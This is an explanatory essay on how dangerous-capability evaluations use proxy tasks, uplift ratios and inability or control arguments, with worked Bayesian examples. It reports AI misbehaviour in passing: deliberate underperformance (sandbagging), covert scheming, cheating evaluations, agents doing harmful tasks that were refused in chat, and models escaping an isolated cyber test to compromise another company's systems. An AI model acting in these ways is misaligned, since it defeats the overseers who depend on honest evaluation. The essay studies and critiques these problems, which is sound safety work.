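# Validating proxy tasks for dangerous AI capabilities: evidence standards and the role of domain experts

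## Why dangerous capabilities are measured by substitute tasks

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, or help a person do it. These evaluations usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems doing AI research on their own. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind evaluate their most capable models, usually before release, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own evaluations. The results influence whether a company releases a model and how strong its safeguards are.

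Hardly any evaluations of dangerous capabilities measure the dangerous task itself. Evaluators instead measure performance on a safer task that seems to require the same abilities, and infer the danger from the score. For example, to learn whether a chatbot could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, they might recruit people with no laboratory experience, give them ordinary cell and DNA work on harmless material, let half of them use the chatbot, and compare the two halves. This is safer because nobody handles anything dangerous, but for the same reason the results may not show whether the chatbot would help a novice grow the dangerous virus.

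### What rules out a direct test

A successful direct test of a dangerous capability would cause the disaster itself, or come close to it. If a novice grew a pandemic virus during a test, they would possess that virus, and one accident could expose people who never agreed to take part. Laws also restrict such tests. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bars its member states from developing or producing biological weapons, many countries extend the ban to individuals through criminal law, and in most places breaking into a computer network without the owner's permission is a crime. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude on ethical and security grounds that researchers have to use substitute tasks.

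The written materials for a faithful test of virus production would be dangerous too, because the steps, common mistakes and marking scheme would together be close to a manual. This is an information hazard, a risk that comes from publishing true information. The same concern applies to explaining evaluation methods. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that developers should publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, except for anything that would alert malicious actors to a new route to harm.

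Scale is another reason to use substitute tasks. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a catastrophe as devastation of a specified severity, such as thousands of deaths, and gives 0.1% as an example of the highest acceptable probability over a period of deployment. Nobody could check a figure that low by counting catastrophes, because it would take about 3,000 independent deployments of that length, with no catastrophe in any of them, to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%.

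### Uplift, baselines and thresholds

The target capability is the dangerous ability that evaluators want to know about, such as helping a novice produce a pathogen. Whether an ability is dangerous depends on who would use it. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, Carter Musheno counts a skill as dangerous only when it weakens a real constraint on a credible route to harm. This route, called the threat pathway, is the sequence of steps by which a given actor would get from intention to harm. The same model can therefore matter much more to a well-equipped laboratory than to a person with no equipment.

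A proxy task is a safe substitute for a dangerous one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines proxy tasks as concrete tasks on which evaluators can feasibly test a model and on which performance correlates with the high-level capability. That correlation is an empirical claim, and someone has to show that it holds.

Uplift is how much better people do with the AI system than with the tools they already have. Vaccaro and colleagues express it as a ratio:

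U = assisted score / unassisted score

If novices with a search engine average 20 points out of 100 on the harmless laboratory task, and novices who also have the chatbot average 50, then the ratio U is 2.5. A ratio of 1 means the chatbot had no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues collected published studies, and those that yield a ratio all concern biological tasks, with ratios from 0.94 to 2.5.

The ratio U, the assisted score divided by the unassisted score, is simple but easy to misread. A rise from 1% to 5% gives U = 5, while a rise from 50% to 90% gives only 1.8, even though the second rise means many more additional people succeed. When the unassisted score is zero, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small study, one person can trigger that flag. If none of ten unassisted novices succeeds and one of ten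 assisted novices does, U is infinite. It is safer to report both scores alongside the ratio.

The unassisted score is a baseline, the score of a comparison group such as novices with internet access or trained experts. Vaccaro and colleagues also want a third condition, in which the AI system does the task alone, because otherwise nobody can tell whether people and the model worked something out together or the people merely passed on the model's output. A danger threshold is the score or finding at which a developer treats the target capability as present or not ruled out. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, the system crosses the threshold if it raises a person with no technical background to the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice".

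### The chain of inference

The verdict "this model does not make it much easier to produce a dangerous virus" depends on a chain of seven links: pathway, step, skill, task, score, threshold and decision. A flaw in any one of them can leave the verdict unsupported.

Evaluators start with a pathway, the steps an attacker would take to cause harm. For example, a small group with a little university biology might have to obtain materials, grow a virus and spread it. The pathway is a poor guide if real attackers would take a route that nobody wrote down. Clymer and colleagues think a red team (people who play the attacker) is unlikely to consider every strategy, and Goemans and colleagues add that governments keep some methods of attack secret. Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about AI systems that act on their own, which might find routes that no human would notice.

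The evaluators pick one step in the pathway, here growing the virus, because they think novices get stuck there. If novices actually get stuck on the materials, help with growing the virus changes little. The evaluators then break the step into skills, such as keeping a culture free of contamination, noticing that something has gone wrong, and guessing why. Much of this is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to write down, so a list of skills drawn from textbooks will probably miss some of it.

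The next step replaces the dangerous task with a similar one, which is why the test is called a proxy. Goemans and colleagues call this substitution, where a claim about one thing becomes a claim about a similar thing, on the assumption that the similarity holds. In the virus example, the assumption can fail in either direction. Success in the study may overstate the danger, because harmless material may be easier to work with than the real virus and participants get a stocked laboratory that an attacker would have to assemble. The study may also understate the danger if a participant fails at some quirk of the harmless workflow that the dangerous one lacks.

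A low score may also reflect poor testing rather than a weak model. The evaluators may have prompted the model badly, withheld tools that a real user would have, or tested a version that refuses to discuss biology. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a system's best performance, and a score means little without an account of that effort. High scores can mislead too. *PACE* (2026), which describes a method for predicting results on long, expensive tests from a small set of cheap questions, acknowledges that a developer who knows the questions could train for them without improving the ability they are meant to measure.

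Any flaw in the baseline carries over to the threshold. Paid volunteers in a study may be less determined than real attackers, as Goemans and colleagues point out, and may work under quite different constraints. People then make the final decision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, after which the company's leadership decides. For years this decision was fairly easy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 recorded that the models' limitations had until then given the company confidence that they were safe to deploy. This is an inability argument, meaning that the system is considered safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing even without safeguards.

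Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching a probability to each claim in such an argument and carrying the probabilities through to the conclusion. Even someone who is 90% sure of each of the seven links, a generous figure, should be only about 48% sure that all seven hold if the errors are independent. The errors in a real evaluation are not independent, and a cautious threshold can allow for some of them, but a long chain of individually reasonable steps can still lead to a weak conclusion.

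### From exam questions to working networks

Some proxies are closer to the target than others. The order below is rough because its last two entries belong to different fields. Laboratory work is about as close as a safe test gets in biology, and a simulated network is about as close as one gets for cyber attacks.

| Proxy | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Whether the system has the relevant facts | Very little: a computer can mark them, for every new model |
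| Troubleshooting questions | Diagnosis of a described failure, which is what a stuck novice needs | Experts' time to write and check them; some questions are hazardous to publish |
| Written plans | Putting many steps in order, with no answer options to choose from | Expert markers, who may disagree; a plan can read well and fail in practice |
| Computer-based agent tasks | Action with tools, and recovery from mistakes | A working test environment, and much more effort on elicitation |
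| Harmless laboratory work | Hands, materials, waiting and tacit knowledge | Months of work, laboratory space, few participants |
| Simulated networks | Long attacks across several machines | Building a realistic network, and keeping the system inside it |

Answering questions is very different from taking actions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, classes the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of multiple-choice questions, as a test of knowledge. It also describes work in which agents operating a web browser attempted harmful tasks that the same underlying model refused in a chat window. An evaluator who had only the chat transcripts would have wrongly concluded that the agents would refuse those tasks too.

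Substitute tasks that closely resemble the dangerous activity take longer to run and cover less of the domain. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that frontier models advance from week to week while a large study with human participants can take months, so the best evidence tends to describe a model that its developer has already replaced. OpenAI responds by running frequent automated evaluations alongside expert-led "deep dives". The psychologist Samuel Messick noted in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that realistic performance tasks take so long that an examiner can set only a few, and so learns a lot about those few and less about the wider domain. A laboratory study of one workflow has the same limitation, whereas a thousand exam questions cover more of the domain in less depth.

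Even the closest proxies cannot fully reproduce real conditions. CSIS lists classified networks, advanced laboratories, military systems and real crises among the things that safe tests cannot reproduce. A cyber test realistic enough to be informative can also turn into a real attack, even if it was designed to be safe. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had left their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face.

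### Validity belongs to the interpretation

Whether a test is valid depends on how its score is interpreted. A pass on a written driving theory test is good evidence that a learner knows the road signs, but poor evidence that the learner can join a motorway in the rain.

Discussions of validity usually start from Messick's view that it is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation of a score. In *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, Messick (1990) called validity "a matter of degree, not all or none" and wrote that new findings can strengthen or undermine it.

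Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, turned the idea into a procedure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how his argument-based approach applies to machine learning. The approach has two parts. The interpretation or use argument lists every inference between the score and the claim someone wants to make. The validity argument is an evaluation of whether those inferences hold. More ambitious claims need more support. For example, a decent experiment can show that novices with a chatbot did better at a particular harmless workflow, but concluding that the chatbot does not help terrorists requires support for all seven links.

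Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that the word "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, whether a score means what people take it to mean and whether a particular use of it is justified. Separating the two is helpful for dangerous capabilities. Biologists and statisticians can settle much of the first question, but whether a given amount of uplift should stop a release also depends on how much risk people are willing to accept.

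Several kinds of evidence can support an interpretation, but content evidence and predictive evidence matter most here. Content evidence shows that the tasks cover the steps and skills of the threat pathway. An examiner would compare the theory test's questions with what drivers have to know, and virologists in the virus example would compare the harmless workflow with the real one. Predictive evidence shows that scores predict results on the target or on something closer to it. For the theory test, the examiner would count later crashes among the people who passed.

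Good content evidence is scarce. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 questions from public AI benchmarks, which found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a benchmark can return the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is supposed to cover. Messick calls this fault construct underrepresentation. Its opposite, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when something extraneous affects the score. For example, a model scores too high if the questions were in its training data, and too low if it refuses to answer.

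Researchers cannot get direct predictive evidence for the same reason they need proxies, since they cannot follow up the novices to see whether they cause pandemics. Messick accepted that researchers must sometimes do without this kind of evidence, though he had small samples and unreliable records in mind. He advised them to rely more on the other evidence and to argue compellingly that it suffices. Vaccaro and colleagues propose first checking whether a proxy predicts results on similar tasks. In the virus example, researchers would test whether success at the harmless workflow predicts success at a second, harder and equally harmless one. They would still have to argue that the result extends to the dangerous virus.

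## What passing or failing a proxy task shows

Developers who cannot test a dangerous task usually treat a model's failure on a safer one as evidence that it would fail the dangerous one too. For example, if a model cannot answer basic questions about viruses, it presumably cannot guide a novice through growing one. Lawrence Chan of the evaluation organisation METR said in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* (around the start of 2025) that AI companies were implicitly relying on low benchmark scores to justify their releases.

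This is the inability argument, and it needs three premises:

1. Any system that can cause the harm can also do the proxy task.
2. The system failed the proxy task.
3. The evaluators tested it well enough that failing means it cannot do the task.

If all three premises are true, the system cannot cause the harm, so any doubt about that conclusion has to be about the premises. For example, someone who cannot press pedals cannot drive a car if driving requires pressing them, but that premise is false for a car with hand controls.

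Clymer and colleagues extended this argument in 2024, adding that the system must stay incapable for as long as it is deployed, and that the red team must be about as good as real attackers at thinking of ways to cause harm. They rated the argument as potentially strong for weak systems, but did not expect it to hold for much more capable ones. They thought a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

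### Routes that skip the proxy

The first premise is that a system that fails the proxy must also be unable to do the more complex dangerous task. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart) treats this as a requirement. This requirement is not met if there is a route to the harm that the evaluators didn't anticipate, because a system could take that route without the skill they tested.

A biology test called ProtocolQA is a likely example. Its designers insert artificial errors into published laboratory protocols and ask the model to find them. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. A model that is bad at finding these errors might therefore still help that attacker with everything else.

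Developers do not always claim that their proxy tasks are necessary to carry out the threat. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one kind of evaluation in which a model attempts activities that "might be necessary". That is a reasonable way to choose tasks, but the inability argument holds only if the activities are in fact necessary.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify the premise for human misuse. Evaluators can work with domain experts to try to identify every route that human attackers would find. This is difficult, especially if the attacker is a state with secret methods, but the goal is at least clear.

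When an AI system acts on its own, evaluators have no such group of people to match, and a route that no human would notice might not require competence at the proxy tasks. For instance, a language model also trained on genomic data might notice a biological threat that human experts had missed. Barnett and Thiergart do not see how anyone could currently justify the necessity premise for such systems. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing whether the system can plan well enough to devise its own strategies. This test helps if the system plans badly, but relying on it is another inability argument, which needs its own proxy for planning.

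The two cases also overlap, because a person with a chatbot can follow a route that the chatbot suggested. Evaluators may therefore have to anticipate routes the model could suggest as well as those the attacker could devise. This hardly matters while the experts who test models have more relevant knowledge than the models can provide. Once models can provide more than the experts know, the necessity premise becomes harder to defend for misuse too.

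### Failing a test and being unable to pass it

A system can fail a test by chance even though it is able to pass. If a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts, it will fail five attempts in a row about 59% of the time. An attacker who can check whether an answer worked may be able to keep trying until one does, so testing each question only once can understate the danger.

Poor elicitation can have a much larger effect. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of whether models could exploit buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo first exploited only 5% of them. Researchers on another project then gave the same model, without retraining it, a better scaffold, meaning software that supplies tools and organises the model's work. It then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed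 several. An evaluator with only the first result could have concluded that the model was nearly harmless at this task.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a system can do, but never an upper bound. Clymer and colleagues are more optimistic. They recommend fine-tuning, in which people do the proxy task and evaluators train the model further on those demonstrations. If the model still fails, they consider this strong evidence that it cannot do the task, at least by the methods that people demonstrated. They also note that fine-tuning could miss an ability if the training doesn't work properly, if there are too few examples, or if the model can succeed only by a different method. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training.

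How much this disagreement matters depends on the threat. For misuse, evaluators only need to get at least as much out of a system as attackers could. They can test a version without safety training and fine-tune it, while the public may have only monitored access to the finished model. Evaluators lose this advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them. For a system that acts on its own, Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators would have to get close to its true limit, because the system might use abilities that nobody managed to elicit.

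An AI system might also fail a proxy task deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this, but evaluators soon began checking for it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in which another AI system read GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made it more confident that the scores and monitoring results were not misleading. These checks are better than assuming that the model was trying, but they rely partly on the developer's answers.

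Even a well-supported inability argument applies only to the system that evaluators tested, and only for a while. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that cannot help develop a biological weapon until it has trained on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. For early warning about future models, developers look for precursor capabilities, weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that both could appear at the same time, for instance because of a single advance in training, and the warning would then come too late.

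### The proxy step in a cyber safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system's risk is acceptable. The 2024 safety case template by Goemans and colleagues states the assumptions about proxies that developers had mostly left implicit.

The example threat is a "technical non-expert" who uses an AI system to attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice, a higher tier of attacker. The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. One set tests whether the solver can find vulnerabilities, and the other whether it can exploit them.

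For a low score to be reassuring, the developer has to defend two claims. The first is that the tasks are adequate, meaning they strongly indicate whether the system could help the attacker in question carry out a realistic attack. Goemans and colleagues say tasks could be adequate because they resemble the necessary steps of the attack, or because success on them predicts success at essential tasks in some other way. The second is that the threshold is adequate, meaning it separates systems that would be useful to a real attacker from those that would not. Their template also includes the assumption, without evidence, that these two claims cover everything that matters about the proxies.

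Showing that a proxy task predicts a dangerous capability is easier than showing that the capability requires the skills the task tests, but it gives weaker grounds for concluding that a system that fails the task lacks the capability. Suppose most people who can break into networks are also good at capture-the-flag challenges. The challenges would then predict hacking ability among people, but this wouldn't show that hacking requires the skills they test. An AI system with an unusual mix of skills could fail the challenges and still help with a network attack.

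Goemans and colleagues suggest two kinds of support. Developers could run experiments in which non-experts and apprentices attempt the challenges with only internet search, or ask experts to estimate how well each type of attacker would do. Both mainly show how different people score, which helps a developer set the threshold, but they don't show that a system scoring below it would be useless against a real network. Goemans and colleagues also suggest testing whether someone can forecast how evaluation results carry over to untested conditions, which comes closer to showing this.

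The template also lists defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the system does badly on. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) adds that confirmation bias could have the same effect, because an evaluator who already believes the model is safe may unintentionally pick tasks that would miss a dangerous capability. Goemans and colleagues suggest that outsiders check the selection, or that developers follow a common standard for tasks.

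Separate scores for each skill may also fail to show what a system can do overall, because skills combine. Suppose a practice network has ten flaws. One system can find four of them and exploit the same four, so it can complete four attacks. Another can find four but exploit only four others, so it cannot complete any attack on its own. Both score 40% on finding flaws and 40% on exploiting them. A person working with the second system may be able to complete some attacks by doing the half that the system cannot.

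Barrett and colleagues estimated how likely these defeaters were to hold by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulate a panel of 50 experts who revised their forecasts over several rounds. The simulated panel put the probability of biased task selection at 66% and of aggregated scores missing real capabilities at 68%. The figures changed little when the researchers repeated the procedure, but this doesn't show that they are accurate, because the same model could make the same mistake every time. Barrett and colleagues also expected more work on a safety case to deal with most of the defeaters.

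Their arithmetic is more informative. For a fragment of the template with seven parts, all of which had to hold, they calculated that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each part. It is hard to imagine anyone being 99.3% sure that a set of hacking puzzles represents attacks on a power grid. A developer could partly get around this by finding several independent arguments for the same claim, so that the claim would still have support if one of them failed.

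### Whether a pass proves anything

Clymer and colleagues say that developers can "easily" provide evidence that a system has a dangerous capability by showing that it succeeds on an array of proxy tasks, but that it is difficult to show that a system lacks the capability. Ho and Berg take almost the opposite view of biology benchmarks. They consider a poor score a good sign that a model adds little risk, and a good score "highly ambiguous".

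The two papers assume different links between the proxy and the harm. A proxy is necessary if every system that can cause the harm would pass it, and sufficient if every system that passes it can cause the harm. Clymer and colleagues treat success on enough proxies as sufficient or nearly sufficient. Ho and Berg treat the biology benchmarks as roughly necessary but far from sufficient, because a model that answers written questions well may still be unable to help an amateur complete the physical work.

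*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) formally defines sufficiency by calling a proxy test "sound" when every output that passes also meets the intended goal. If Ŝ is the set of outputs that pass and S\* is the set that meet the goal, soundness means that Ŝ is a subset of S\*. Raising the pass mark can remove outputs from Ŝ but cannot add any, so a sound test stays sound when it becomes stricter.

The same reasoning applies to systems. The inability argument needs the reverse relation, that every dangerous system passes the test. Raising the pass mark may cause some dangerous systems to fail. Harder tests are therefore better for showing that a system is dangerous but worse for showing that it isn't. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing easier versions of a task to show a margin of safety, because a model that fails even an easy version is probably far from being able to do the dangerous one.

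Clymer and colleagues define a proxy as a task that a system must be able to do in order to carry out the harmful strategy. Passing a proxy therefore does not guarantee that the system can carry out the whole strategy. Whether a pass shows danger depends on how close the proxy is to the target. In one of their examples, a system independently sets up an account on an online marketplace for paid tasks, which is a step it would actually need to take to earn money on the internet. In another, a system scores above 50% on questions about biological weapons, which does not show whether anyone could use its answers to build one.

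A system can also pass without having the skill that the test is meant to measure. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) describes systems that reach the required score by exploiting statistical patterns in the proxy task. Evaluators cannot distinguish these systems from capable ones by the score alone. Some systems cheat, and METR found many cases when it reviewed GPT-5's reasoning.

Clymer and colleagues are mostly right about proxies that closely resemble the harmful act, and Ho and Berg are right about good scores on written biology tests. Ho and Berg's trust in poor scores needs more qualification, because it is justified only if elicitation was good and the tested skill is necessary. Their own criticism of ProtocolQA gives a reason to doubt that for at least one common test.

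### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much a pass or a fail should change someone's mind. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 20% chance that a system can help a novice produce a dangerous pathogen. A system with this capability would pass the proxy 95% of the time, and one without it would pass 60% of the time.

Out of 100 such systems, 20 would have the capability and 80 would not. Nineteen of the 20 would pass, along with 48 of the 80. That makes 67 passes, of which 19 come from dangerous systems, so a pass raises the chance of danger from 20% to about 28%. Among the 33 systems that fail, only one is dangerous, so a fail lowers the chance to about 3%. In Bayes' rule, where D means that the system is dangerous, the calculation for a fail is:

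P(D | fail) = (0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.80) ≈ 0.03

These numbers illustrate Ho and Berg's position. Dangerous systems almost never fail the proxy task, so a fail is strong evidence that a system is not dangerous. A pass is only weak evidence of danger, because most harmless systems pass too.

Now suppose another route to the pathogen does not require the tested skill. Some dangerous systems will lack that skill, so perhaps only 70% of the dangerous systems pass. Six of the 20 dangerous systems now fail, along with 32 of the 80 harmless ones, so a system that fails has about a 16% chance of being dangerous. Evaluators who knew about the other route would hardly be reassured by the same failed test.

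The table compares this with three other changes to the test, all starting from the same 20%.

| Situation | Dangerous systems that pass | Harmless systems that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Another route skips the proxy | 70% | 60% | 23% | 16% |
| Poor elicitation hides a quarter of passes | 71% | 45% | 28% | 12% |
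| Much harder test | 60% | 5% | 75% | 10% |
| Almost every system passes | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |

Poor elicitation doesn't change what a pass means, but it makes a fail only about a quarter as reassuring as it seems. Of these tests, only the harder one makes a pass alarming, but dangerous systems also fail it more often. In the last row, the test has saturated, so neither result changes the estimate.

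If the system also failed a second test with the same pass rates, the chance that it is dangerous would fall to about 0.4%, provided the two tests' errors were independent. They usually aren't, because proxies for the same skill tend to be wrong for the same reason. For example, a system that has found a way to cause harm without knowing virology could fail ten virology tests and still be dangerous.

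### Recent inability arguments

The 2024 papers described how an inability argument could work. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a detailed one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances. It then used proxy tasks to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

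*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes outside reviewers' search for routes to harm that skipped the proxy. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In August 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither disaster required stealth, because the people involved already had access to important systems and the ordinary checks failed.

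Both incidents were accidents, so they do not show that a scheming model could do the same on purpose. But they undermine Google DeepMind's claim that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm, which it had used to argue that stealth was necessary. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

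The reviewers also asked, as in the worked example, whether the test results were more likely if the company's claim was true than if it was false. They did not publish probabilities, because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show expert stealth on these tasks, and only weak support for the claim that it lacked the ability that would matter in deployment. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. They noted that the company had not ruled out sandbagging, and that it was trying to build many of the abilities that would make its argument fail.

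It is unclear whether Google DeepMind relied on this safety case when it decided to deploy the model, and much of the other work on AI safety cases is still theoretical. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) builds a case about deceptive AI and weapons of mass destruction from existing "sketches". *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) tries out a method for showing whether decision-makers understand a safety case, using the example of a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. The paper focuses on scheming partly because Google DeepMind's case was available to build on. It also notes that AI developers do not currently give their customers safety cases for general-purpose models.

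In 2025 Anthropic gave up part of the inability argument for biological weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4, it said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training build such weapons. It applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, without having shown that the model was dangerous. Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified, even though they did not consider the existing tests strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. Their view is consistent because failing to show that a model is safe does not show that it is dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic described biology as a "zone of ambiguity" because its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily.

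The evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted in the Transformer article that inability arguments would fail within a year. He was right about this part of biology, but developers still use these arguments for harder capabilities. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not with novel ones. It also judged that the model was not close to replacing its research staff.

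Some recent assessments compare a new model with an older one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance capabilities beyond the company's most capable model. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 5 was below its threshold for automated AI research because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This is a sensible shortcut if the same tests and elicitation work equally well on both models. But any mistake in assessing the older model carries over to the new one, and the new model could score lower on every automated test and still be better at something those tests don't measure.

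METR now recommends a different kind of evidence for AI systems that might act against their developers. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers whether the systems are misaligned, whether they could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much they are speeding up AI research. Chan had expected a change like this. He told Transformer that the claim would shift from "the AI cannot do dangerous things" to the AI being unable to do them while people are watching closely.

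Clymer and colleagues call the newer claim a control argument and support it with the same premises about proxy tasks as the inability argument. Evaluators have to find tasks that a system must be able to do to evade its safeguards, and show that it fails them even after proper elicitation. An unanticipated way around the safeguards would defeat this argument, just as an unanticipated route to the harm defeats the inability argument.

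## Matching proxy tasks to the steps of a real attack

Inability arguments and control arguments both depend on evaluators having picked the right tasks. Content evidence is the support for that choice, and evaluators produce it by working from the attack towards the test:

1. Choose an actor and a harm, and write down what the actor already has.
2. Break the pathway into steps.
3. Find the steps that stop this actor today.
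4. Derive tasks for those steps.
5. Record every step and skill that no task covers.

### Choosing the actor and the steps

CSIS compares an actor's position to a ladder in front of a gate. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor, and its height represents how hard that point is to reach, regardless of how severe the harm would be. The ladder is the actor's resources, such as money, staff, materials and expertise. Every actor starts with some rungs, and an AI system can add some of the missing ones. For example, it can explain uranium enrichment, but it can't supply centrifuges. The same added rung matters far more to an actor who lacks only that one than to an actor who lacks ten.

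*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how the benefit of AI varies by type of attacker. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but still have to do the physical work. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can do more with the same information. Insiders are already past many of the checks that would stop an outsider. States gain less in relative terms, although a small improvement to a large programme could matter more in absolute terms.

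Chan and colleagues also think that people who have studied basic biology at university may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A developer that tests only complete novices could therefore underestimate the uplift for a group that is more likely to succeed.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical list of the steps in a biological attack: a malicious intention, an idea, biological data such as a genome, a live organism, growth and testing, and release. The chain behind the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has similar stages, but the middle ones form a loop of designing, building, testing and learning. The loop is more realistic because an attacker whose first attempt fails will probably try to work out why and try again, which takes a skill that a straight list of steps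 leaves out.

Listing the steps of an attack is easier than finding out which ones stop people. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, who built a biology test for AI agents, recommend basing threat models on past attempts at bioterrorism and on what new technology might allow. There have been few past attempts, so these models depend heavily on expert judgement. Peppin and colleagues criticised studies of chatbots in 2024 for concentrating on access to information, which is typically an early stage, and knew of no empirical study that connected it to the later stages.

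The answer also goes out of date. Once a model helps people past one obstacle, the next one stops them, and evaluators need new tasks for it.

### Where the tasks come from

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is based on threat models, which describe how an AI system might help someone carry out a biological, cyber or chemical attack. Academics and consultants used these to write 4,157 multiple-choice questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The biology questions cover past biological attacks, published research on enhanced pathogens, laboratory methods and ways of measuring a virus's properties. Because anyone can download the questions, Li and colleagues left out some sensitive areas and covered release only in the questions about past attacks, so coverage is thin in some of the most dangerous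 areas.

WMDP was also meant to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models. Ho and Berg think this may be why many of its questions resemble a science quiz more than laboratory work. The benchmark is close to saturated. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four open-weight models scored between 78% and 86% on the 1,273 biology questions, and none was among the strongest models available.

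The research organisation FutureHouse released LAB-Bench in 2024 to test whether AI systems could help ordinary biologists with tasks such as reading figures, handling DNA sequences and fixing protocols. An attacker would need some of these skills too, but FutureHouse did not choose them for that reason.

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes the compromises in the original benchmark, which used multiple-choice answers because they are easy to mark and showed the model a figure on its own instead of inside a paper. The new version removes many of these simplifications, and accuracy on matching groups of tasks was 26% to 46% lower, depending on the model. Many of the questions are also new, so realism may not explain the whole drop, but the original scores overstated how well models would do under more realistic conditions.

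ProtocolQA, the test with planted errors, is part of LAB-Bench. In the new version, an expert changes something in a working protocol, such as an incubation temperature, so that the experiment would clearly fail. The expert then describes the failed result and asks for the cause. Because the expert planted the error, the correct answer is known for certain. But Ho and Berg doubt that planted errors resemble real ones. A real failure may have several causes, and the written protocol may be fine.

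Newer tests draw on real mistakes and changes. *LabCompiler* (2026) combines planted errors with errors that experts found in protocols written by teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition for students. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) derives its tasks from changes that scientists made to published protocols during their own experiments. These records are better evidence of what goes wrong in a laboratory, though they include only problems that somebody noticed and wrote down.

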